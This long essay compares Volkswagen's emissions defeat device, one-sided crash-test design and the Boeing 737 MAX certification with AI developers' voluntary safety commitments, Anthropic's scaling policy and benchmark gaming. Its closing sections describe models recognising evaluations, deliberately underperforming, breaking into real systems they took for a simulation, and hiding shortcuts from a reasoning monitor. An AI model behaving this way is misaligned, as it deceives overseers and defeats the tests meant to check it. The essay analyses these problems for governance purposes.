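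Volkswagen's software could easily recognise an emissions test because the test follows a published sequence of speeds. A technician drives the car through the sequence on rollers, so that its wheels turn while it stands still. Every car goes through the same sequence, which makes the results comparable and lets an independent laboratory repeat them. In the American city test, a car covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, analysed the software and found that it used signals such as the time and distance travelled to detect a test. A car in ordinary traffic is very unlikely to keep matching the distance that a tested car would have covered at each moment.

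Volkswagen's software weakened some of a car's emission controls when the car did not seem to be under test. The Clean Air Act bans such software, which is known as a defeat device. A catalytic converter cleans exhaust passively, but many newer controls depend on the engine's computer, and running them properly has drawbacks. One of the systems Volkswagen used traps nitrogen oxides for 30 to 300 seconds. The engine then has to run on a richer fuel mixture for a few seconds to clear the trap. This uses more fuel and produces more soot, which collects in a filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the company was required to make it last 120,000.

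Around 2012, hardware began to fail in some of Volkswagen's diesel cars. According to a Justice Department account that DieselNet published, the company's engineers thought the cause might be that these cars were driving around in test mode, with their emissions controls always on, which put more stress on the exhaust system.

The official checks on cars already in use did not detect the software. According to the Congressional Research Service, manufacturers ran one set of these checks themselves, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year at its own laboratory. Repeating a standard laboratory test could not help much, because the software was written to pass it.

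Outside researchers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing its cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that, on five California routes that included motorways, city streets and mountain roads, one car exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. Both cars passed the official test in the California regulator's laboratory, one with about half the permitted emissions and the other with a little over a third. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens.

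The third car met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road. Thompson and colleagues warn against generalising from three vehicles. Still, one car is enough to show that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving, at least on flatter roads.

The study appeared in May 2014. The EPA and the California regulator pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that its cars contained a second set of engine settings for use only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The violations covered about 590,000 vehicles in the United States, going back to the 2009 model year, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the limit. The settlement included $4.3 billion in penalties, three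 years' probation and an outside monitor, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*.

Other companies' cars, like Volkswagen's, polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. Contag and colleagues found a simpler defeat device, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X. They also found strong evidence that the same supplier, Bosch, wrote the code for both carmakers, which then activated it. Cars can also pollute more on the road without a defeat device, because a company can legally tune an engine for the speeds and temperatures of a gentle test. Across 11 major markets, according to ICCT (2017), diesel cars and vans that had passed their laboratory tests emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limit in real driving. The same research attributes about 1,100 American deaths in 2015 to excess nitrogen oxides from diesel vehicles. Heavy vehicles such as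 lorries caused ten times as much of that harm as cars, so all diesel cars, including those not made by Volkswagen, would account for roughly 100 of the deaths.

European officials knew about this gap before the scandal. ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a working group that was already preparing an on-road test. The European Union began requiring such a test for new models in 2017.

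### The untested side of the car

Crash tests offer a cleaner comparison, because engineers can crash the same model in two ways when its maker expected only one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit funded by car insurers, crashes cars, publishes ratings and gives awards. It has no legal power, so a manufacturer that ignores it loses only publicity and perhaps sales.

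In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which a quarter of a car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. The test imitates clipping a tree or a pole, and it is difficult because the impact misses most of the structure that absorbs energy in an ordinary head-on crash. At first, 11 of 13 small SUVs were rated "marginal" or "poor", the two lowest ratings, according to *2013 Toyota RAV4 Poor in Small Overlap Test*. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating of "good".

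IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that already had good ratings on the driver's side.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
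| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the passenger's door came open. On the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. IIHS's *Small overlap front* ratings for the RAV4 record that Toyota had reinforced the driver's side after the original design, but not the passenger's side. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical with their bumper covers off, but both did substantially worse on the passenger's side. IIHS suspected that the makers had used a stronger material or added a few millimetres of metal on one side only.

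The best evidence that the test itself caused the lopsidedness comes from a smaller experiment in the same study. IIHS also crashed the passenger's side of the RAV4 using its older test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the car's width, and the car did well enough for a good rating. Safety organisations in countries that drive on the left run that test on the right side of the car, where their drivers sit, so a company selling the same model worldwide had reason to strengthen both sides. The RAV4's passenger side was weak in the 25% test, which only IIHS routinely ran, and only on the left.

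It would be unfair to blame all of this on cynicism. Every car has a driver but many have no passenger, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. Cars are also slightly asymmetrical because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals help to brace the driver's side. But the untested side still mattered, because more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

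Results improved quickly once IIHS began rating the passenger's side. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports the first official ratings, in which no midsize car had a marginal or poor structure. Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Crash-Tests Compact SUVs for Passenger Safety* (2018) reports good ratings for five of seven small SUVs, though the Ford Escape was rated poor. By the end of that year, a car needed a good passenger-side rating to win the institute's highest award, and IIHS's *Challenge accepted* (2018) lists 30 models that had won it. Apart from the Mazda CX-5, these models were not among the seven in the original study, so the figures do not measure the effect exactly.

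In a crash test of the 2015 Toyota RAV4, the lower part of the hinge pillar moved 40 centimetres into the cabin on the passenger's side. Toyota redesigned the car for 2019, and in two tests of the new version the pillar moved 5 and 6 centimetres, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front* ratings for that model. A redesign changes many things at once, and Toyota might have strengthened the passenger's side anyway, but it had left that side alone when it reinforced the driver's side a few years earlier.

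Something similar happened in the back seat. The older 40% test, which began in 1995, used only one dummy, in the driver's seat. To do well, carmakers developed better airbags and seat belts that absorb some of the force on the chest, but often fitted them only in front. IIHS (2025) reports that in newer vehicles an adult wearing a seat belt now has a higher risk of fatal injury in the back than in the front. The front may have improved faster, so this does not mean that back seats became more dangerous.

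In 2022 IIHS added a second dummy, seated behind the driver, to its front overlap crash test. TFLcar's *IIHS Updates Front Overlap Crash Test to Measure Rear Passenger Injuries* (2022) reports that only two of the first 15 small SUVs received a good rating. By early 2025 about 60% of that year's tested models were rated good or acceptable. The Hyundai Sonata received the lowest rating in 2023 only because of its back seat. NPR's *Back seats aren’t as safe as they should be* reports that Hyundai has since added the missing technology, and IIHS (2026) lists the Sonata among the winners of its highest award. No minivan won an award in 2025 or 2026, although families buy minivans largely to carry people in the back. Some manufacturers have responded to the publicity much faster than others, and IIHS cannot order the rest to follow.

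### What the regulator did not know about the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency has too few engineers to check every part itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking. AirInsight describes how Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, judged on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs met the agency's requirements. Boeing paid their salaries, which created a conflict of interest. Auditors whom AI companies hire to check their safety claims could face a similar one.

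Aircraft certification relies heavily on analysis. The manufacturer works out how a system could fail, and how serious and how likely each failure would be. The most serious failures must be extremely improbable. The seriousness of some failures depends on how quickly the pilots react, and federal guidelines assume that pilots react to these failures within four seconds.

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down during normal flight. Boeing expected pilots to deal with this even though most did not know that MCAS existed, according to Plane & Pilot's *House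 Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond quickly enough if MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, activated unexpectedly. In a flight simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose an unexpected activation and respond, and described the condition as "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

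The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated Boeing and the FAA for 18 months. Its Democratic staff wrote the final report, which blamed both, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), criticises faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Investigators also documented several cases in which Boeing employees serving as authorised representatives failed to pass important safety information to the FAA, though some of them had raised concerns inside Boeing.

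According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee's report called withholding the simulator test result "inconceivable and inexcusable" but found that no rule had required Boeing to share it. This finding is especially relevant to minimal compliance, and the committee treated it as a strong argument for such a rule. But not all of Boeing's conduct was lawful. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA, over what two of its pilots told the agency about MCAS.

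Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and it did not return to service in the United States until late 2020. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compares two sensors and cannot keep pushing the nose down, and the FAA required pilots to train for the failure in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with these employees' work.

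The 2020 reforms kept delegation in place. It is hard to tell how much safer they have made new aircraft, because airliners crash so rarely that several years without a crash prove little. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died, and the mistake was made in the factory, whereas the reforms dealt mainly with design.

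### Do reluctant companies improve only what someone measures?

Volkswagen, the RAV4 and the back seats all fit the second half of the hypothesis, that companies neglect what nobody measures. But companies do not always neglect it. The Buick Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides when no one was testing the passenger's side, and the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on both. The third diesel car met the limit on most roads even though only a laboratory result counted. These manufacturers may have cared more, or they may have found it cheaper to build a car that way. The tests do not show which explanation is right.

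The first half, about real conditions, is less accurate. The EPA certified cars with catalytic converters by running them on rollers in a laboratory, and IIHS crashes cars into a barrier in a test hall, yet both tests led to improvements on the road. IIHS (2025) reports that drivers of cars rated good in the driver-side 25% test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash of any kind than drivers of cars rated poor. For the older 40% test, the difference is 46% in head-on crashes between similar vehicles. People who buy better-rated cars may also drive more carefully, so the ratings may not account for all of these differences, but they probably account for some.

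A better explanation is that these tests were hard to pass without making the product better. A car's body cannot detect an approaching test barrier and stiffen itself, so the manufacturer has to build a stronger car. An engine's computer can detect a test and change how the engine runs, which let Volkswagen pass emissions tests with software alone. Some AI models, like Volkswagen's engines, behave differently when they recognise a test. Testing on real roads helped to expose Volkswagen because it removed the signals that the software used to detect a test.

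Companies also respond to tests and rules they expect but do not yet face. IIHS announced in 2016 that it was considering passenger-side ratings, and many of the midsize cars in its first official group already had improved airbags that seemed designed for the new test. The pulp mills likewise bought cleaner equipment because they expected a rule. This suggests that a regulator can get some of the benefit of a new test before it starts, if companies believe the test is coming. Such expectations may also explain why American carmakers kept developing converters while asking Washington for delays.

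Boeing's case shows that measurement is of limited use if the results stay inside the company. The simulator test was fairly realistic, and it contradicted an assumption on which the aircraft's safety depended. The result would have given a regulator good reason to question the design, but only employees of Boeing, which wanted the aircraft certified, saw it. Volkswagen's engineers also knew what their cars emitted on the road, but a university could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust. No outsider could easily have tested how pilots would react to software that the pilots did not know existed.

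These cases are a poor guide to how often any of this happens, because they are famous for being unusually successful or scandalous. It is also unclear how reluctant some of the companies were, particularly the carmakers that followed the institute's advice to start with the driver's side. The cases are more useful for showing how a test can go wrong and how long that can take to notice. Volkswagen sold cars with the defeat device for about six years before regulators exposed it. IIHS took 27 years to put a dummy in the back seat of its 40% test, even though it could study thousands of fatal crashes every year for what its tests had missed.

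## How good is the safety work AI developers have volunteered?

Volkswagen and Boeing answered to regulators who could punish them. AI developers spent several years with nobody able to compel them, so what they did in that time helps show what regulatory pressure adds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments as the one that operates in practice for the most capable systems. Rost also rates them the weakest design of the six, though these ratings are one person's judgment.

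### What sixteen companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, protect model weights from theft, share information about dangers with governments and each other, and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

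Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. One was whether a company had a programme for detecting employees who might steal model weights. The researchers gave a company a point on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

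| Joined | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. They did worst on protecting model weights, where at least ten of them scored zero. The average for that commitment was 23% in the detailed results but 17% in the paper's summary, because the two differ on whether Palantir earned full credit or none.

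Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and images, averaging 92%. But half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies got full marks without having to do anything.

Every company published something about its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for all the dangers the commitment listed, and only those two had agreed to give a US government institute direct access to their models for testing.

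A low score may just mean that a company did not publish what it did. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reports, and a company has a good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

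The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. Companies that joined earlier scored higher, but Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem made the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme hard to judge.

### Safeguards that came before the law

Some developers did substantial safety work before any law required it. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. This safety framework consisted largely of promises to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

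The policy also led Anthropic to build new safeguards. To meet its own standard on chemical and biological weapons, the company developed classifiers that automatically filter dangerous requests and answers. It activated the full set of safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic says some other companies have built similar classifiers.

That is Anthropic's own account, but others support parts of it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* agrees that voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

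Governments were already asking developers for commitments and discussing laws in these years, so some companies may have acted because they expected regulation, as the pulp mills did. Still, the classifiers are evidence that AI developers will do some safety work without a law forcing them.

### The charge of safetywashing

Critics doubt that all of this work deserves to be called safety work. In 2022 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, proposed the word "safetywashing" by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. One example of greenwashing was the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels, which probably does a little good but also cuts the hotel's water bill. The writer's AI example was a company that trained models to operate other software and called this the safest path to general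 intelligence. Another user remembered hearing "safetywashing" often among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

The forum's users also discussed a possible remedy, a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces the risk of human extinction. One user expected people to fill it in as a formality just before a deadline. Another replied that even a contorted written explanation gives critics something specific to challenge.

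The term later entered academic research, where Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied it to safety benchmarks that mostly track a model's general ability. Critics now make similar accusations against whole companies. These accusations need not imply deliberate deception, because sincere researchers can gradually come to believe whatever helps their employer's finances or reputation.

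It helps to judge how much safety work reduces the danger separately from what the company claims about it. Larkfield's weekend test is weak, but the company is being honest if it describes the test as a quick first check. It is safetywashing if it tells investors that the test proves its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, even if its managers believe the claim.

Internal evidence, such as emails, could support the charge by showing that Larkfield had fixed the release date before the test and would have ignored a bad result, or that its own researchers thought the public claims went too far. A release that Larkfield delayed because of a test would count against the charge, as would a safeguard that independent experts tried hard to break and couldn't. The cost of the work is a less reliable guide, because a company can spend a lot on a useless test, and a cheap filter may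 prevent serious harm.

The public evidence is often inconclusive. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit under the White House commitments for a programme that rewards people who report security flaws. Wang and colleagues gave the company no point for this because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Salesforce may have claimed too much or described the programme badly.

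### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is a particularly difficult case because it asks the public to see it as a safety company. It promised in its original policy to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, until it could follow the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

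Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safety measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from the more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry. It states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

In the new version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their precautions.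 Neither promise applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless, though Anthropic could still choose to wait.

Anthropic blames the change partly on the difficulty of measuring danger. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. The company had hoped that a model crossing a clear threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but they were harder to persuade without clear evidence that a model had crossed one.

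Anthropic also expected more help from governments than it got, and it thinks a single developer may be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also worries that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

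Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It says it rejected this option because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Admitting that the promise had changed was more honest than this kind of creative compliance with its own rule.

The new policy also added some obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish a plan with nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress toward them. If a report covering a highly capable model leaves out important information, Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers.

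Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, because the earlier promises did produce the classifiers. But Anthropic dropped the pledge before its models reached the levels at which it expected the required safeguards to become very hard to provide. Outsiders therefore have good reason to doubt that a voluntary promise will hold when it becomes hard to keep.

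### The statement against Anthropic, and its chief executive's defence

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short statement it had organised. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

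*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Such a varied group is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but most of the signatories have no inside knowledge of its safety work, and some run AI companies.

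Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered similar criticisms a month earlier. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had listed nine of the company's actions, including the change to its policy, that seemed to conflict with its stated concern for safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amodei's reply, which listed nine decisions that had cost the company money but made AI safer.

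The most striking of these was Anthropic's delayed release of Mythos, a powerful new class of models. Anthropic had the first Mythos models in February 2026, but until June it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, while it built stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei estimated that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. Most of the delay came after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so the company was still willing to hold back a model without such a pledge.

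Amodei also said that Anthropic's biological safeguards were strict enough for rivals to use them as a selling point against it, and that the company had supported California's AI safety law when this was politically risky. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that its position on safety could provoke political backlash. This fits the second claim, but companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, so it is weak evidence that supporting the law harmed Anthropic.

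Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the nine decisions had substantial downsides, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's examples better. Two of these were a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and a letter to Congress that blamed incidents in which Claude broke into outside computer systems on a faulty test set-up rather than on the model's goals. Anthropic later backed away from that letter.

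Anthropic may be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, ranked nine AI developers on safety and put Anthropic first, with a C+ (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*). Four months later Max Tegmark, who founded and chairs the institute, signed the statement against Anthropic.

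### How competition can make a willing developer reluctant

Anthropic's argument about pausing alone applies more generally. Suppose Larkfield's managers would give up $40 million in sales to learn what the two-month biological weapons test can tell them. If every rival also waits, the delay costs Larkfield $30 million, and it runs the test. If a rival releases first and takes its customers, the delay costs $100 million, and Larkfield skips the test, though its managers are just as worried about biological weapons. A law that made every rival wait would bring the cost back to $30 million, so Larkfield might welcome a rule that it would not have followed alone.

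Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Weaker safety commitments may also speed up AI development, which would give companies a reason to weaken their commitments further, a vicious cycle described in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.

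Bans on military use may be another example. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed course and began to seek defence partnerships, which xAI and the French company Mistral were already seeking. Competition is a plausible reason, but some executives may have changed their minds about whether military work is wrong.

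Developers can also use competition as an excuse. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and warning that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the incentives but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei maintains that a company has far more influence on the rest of the industry if its models are among the most advanced. That may be true, but a company that reasons this way can justify skipping almost any precaution that would make it lose its lead.

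*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that companies that build dangerous technology because they think they can do it more safely than their competitors also have a duty to do everything they can to change the situation that forces them to race. On this view, a willing developer would push for strict rules that bind both itself and its rivals. Anthropic's record on this is mixed, since it supported California's law but later proposed overriding parts of state law.

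### Can outsiders tell who is willing?

Kagan and colleagues interviewed pulp mill managers at length and could compare their answers with pollution figures. Outsiders rarely get that kind of access to an AI developer, and those who do have no agreed measure of a model's danger to compare with its managers' answers. A reluctant developer can sign the same pledge as a willing one and publish a similar safety framework.

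Rankings of developers depend heavily on what the rankers value. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, but told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral argues that releasing weights lets customers add the safety controls they need, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. A low score could therefore reflect disagreement about how to make AI safe, as well as a lack of effort.

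A reluctant company has less reason to make costly decisions for safety than to make pledges, so those decisions are better evidence of commitment. The Mythos delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will accept some losses for safety. But Amodei acknowledged that critics could find an ulterior motive for every decision on the list, and outsiders cannot see the discussions that led to those decisions.

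Outside reviewers can see more if the company gives them access. Under Anthropic's new policy, a reviewer must have no financial stake in the company and must be free to publish criticism. The evaluation group METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2026. It agreed that the risk was low but questioned how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Reviews like this can reveal weak reasoning and undisclosed problems, but they give only indirect evidence about how the company would behave if safety became much more expensive.

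A developer's behaviour can also change quickly. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. One state agency asked less of a pulp mill it trusted, but an AI regulator that did the same for a developer would need to keep checking whether the company still deserved that trust.

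## Can a rule measure whether an AI system is safe?

A regulator that has to keep checking a developer needs something to measure, and the choice of measure matters most when the developer is reluctant. A company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous will notice a poor test and look for a better one. A reluctant company will stop testing once it passes the test the rule requires, so its compliance is only as good a sign of safety as that test.

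Suppose the law let Larkfield release a model only if it scored below 60% on the 200 microbiology questions. Even if low scores were a good sign of safety when lawmakers chose the test, they might not be after Larkfield had spent months trying to get its models under 60%. Many measures work well until people have a reason to manipulate them. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy.

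### Safety scores that rise with ability

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. In 2024 Ren and colleagues investigated whether popular safety benchmarks measured safety. They suspected that many scores rose simply because models were becoming more capable, which would make it easy to present capability gains as safety progress, a practice called safetywashing.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination on which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the capability ranking matched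 each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative one would mean more capable models tended to look less safe.

Scores on two benchmarks of "alignment" with human preferences mostly tracked capability. MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades answers to 80 questions, each with follow-ups, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, had a 62.1% correlation. The capability tests themselves had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues counted only correlations below 40% as low. Scores on both benchmarks also closely followed the amount of computing power developers used to train the models.

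If a law required a higher MT-Bench score, Larkfield could comply by training a bigger model, which it wanted to do anyway. The bigger model might also be better at helping someone make a weapon.

Such benchmarks can still be relevant to safety despite the study's findings, because more capable models make fewer careless mistakes and are safer in that respect. The two alignment benchmarks are also easy to criticize, because they measure whether people like a model's answers. Ren and colleagues included them because AI companies treated work on human preferences as safety research. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

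Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be distinct from capability, so they recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. A regulator could easily make the same check before writing a benchmark into a rule. The check would not reveal whether a developer had trained its model to do well on the benchmark without making the model safer.

The models in that study are now far out of date, and the gaming of benchmarks has become a more pressing concern. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Cotra also writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

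### When a model recognises the test

A test result is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way when nobody is testing it. Some models can notice clues that they are being tested, such as an oddly convenient temptation or a company that does not exist. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Suppose Larkfield tests its model in 100 situations where it could cheat, and the model cheats in two, an overall rate of 2%. If the model recognised 80 of the situations as tests and behaved well in all of them, it cheated in two of the 20 it took to be real, a rate of 10%. Larkfield cannot calculate the second rate unless it knows which situations the model recognised.

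Volkswagen's engineers wrote their defeat device deliberately, but an AI developer could produce something similar by accident. Developers train models on huge numbers of artificial tasks, and a model may learn good habits that apply only in settings that resemble those tasks. A willing developer can therefore be misled by its own tests, and a regulator cannot solve the problem just by finding out whether the company is honest.

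Developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses both evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Deliberate underperformance is a particular problem for a rule like Larkfield's, under which a model passes by getting questions wrong.

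A model's beliefs about testing can also make it behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Such attacks would have been a normal part of a simulated exercise, but Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

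Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, much as researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road instead of in the laboratory. But those researchers could be sure that the car's software would treat a real road as normal driving. AI testers often have to build an imitation of a company's files, staff and customers, and they may not know which detail would reveal to the AI system that it is being tested.

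### The penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can contain clues about whether a model is safe. A monitor can detect when a model writes that it seems to be in a test or that it will cheat. A regulator might be tempted to require developers to keep such statements below some limit.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of getting a good score without properly doing the task. Those that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

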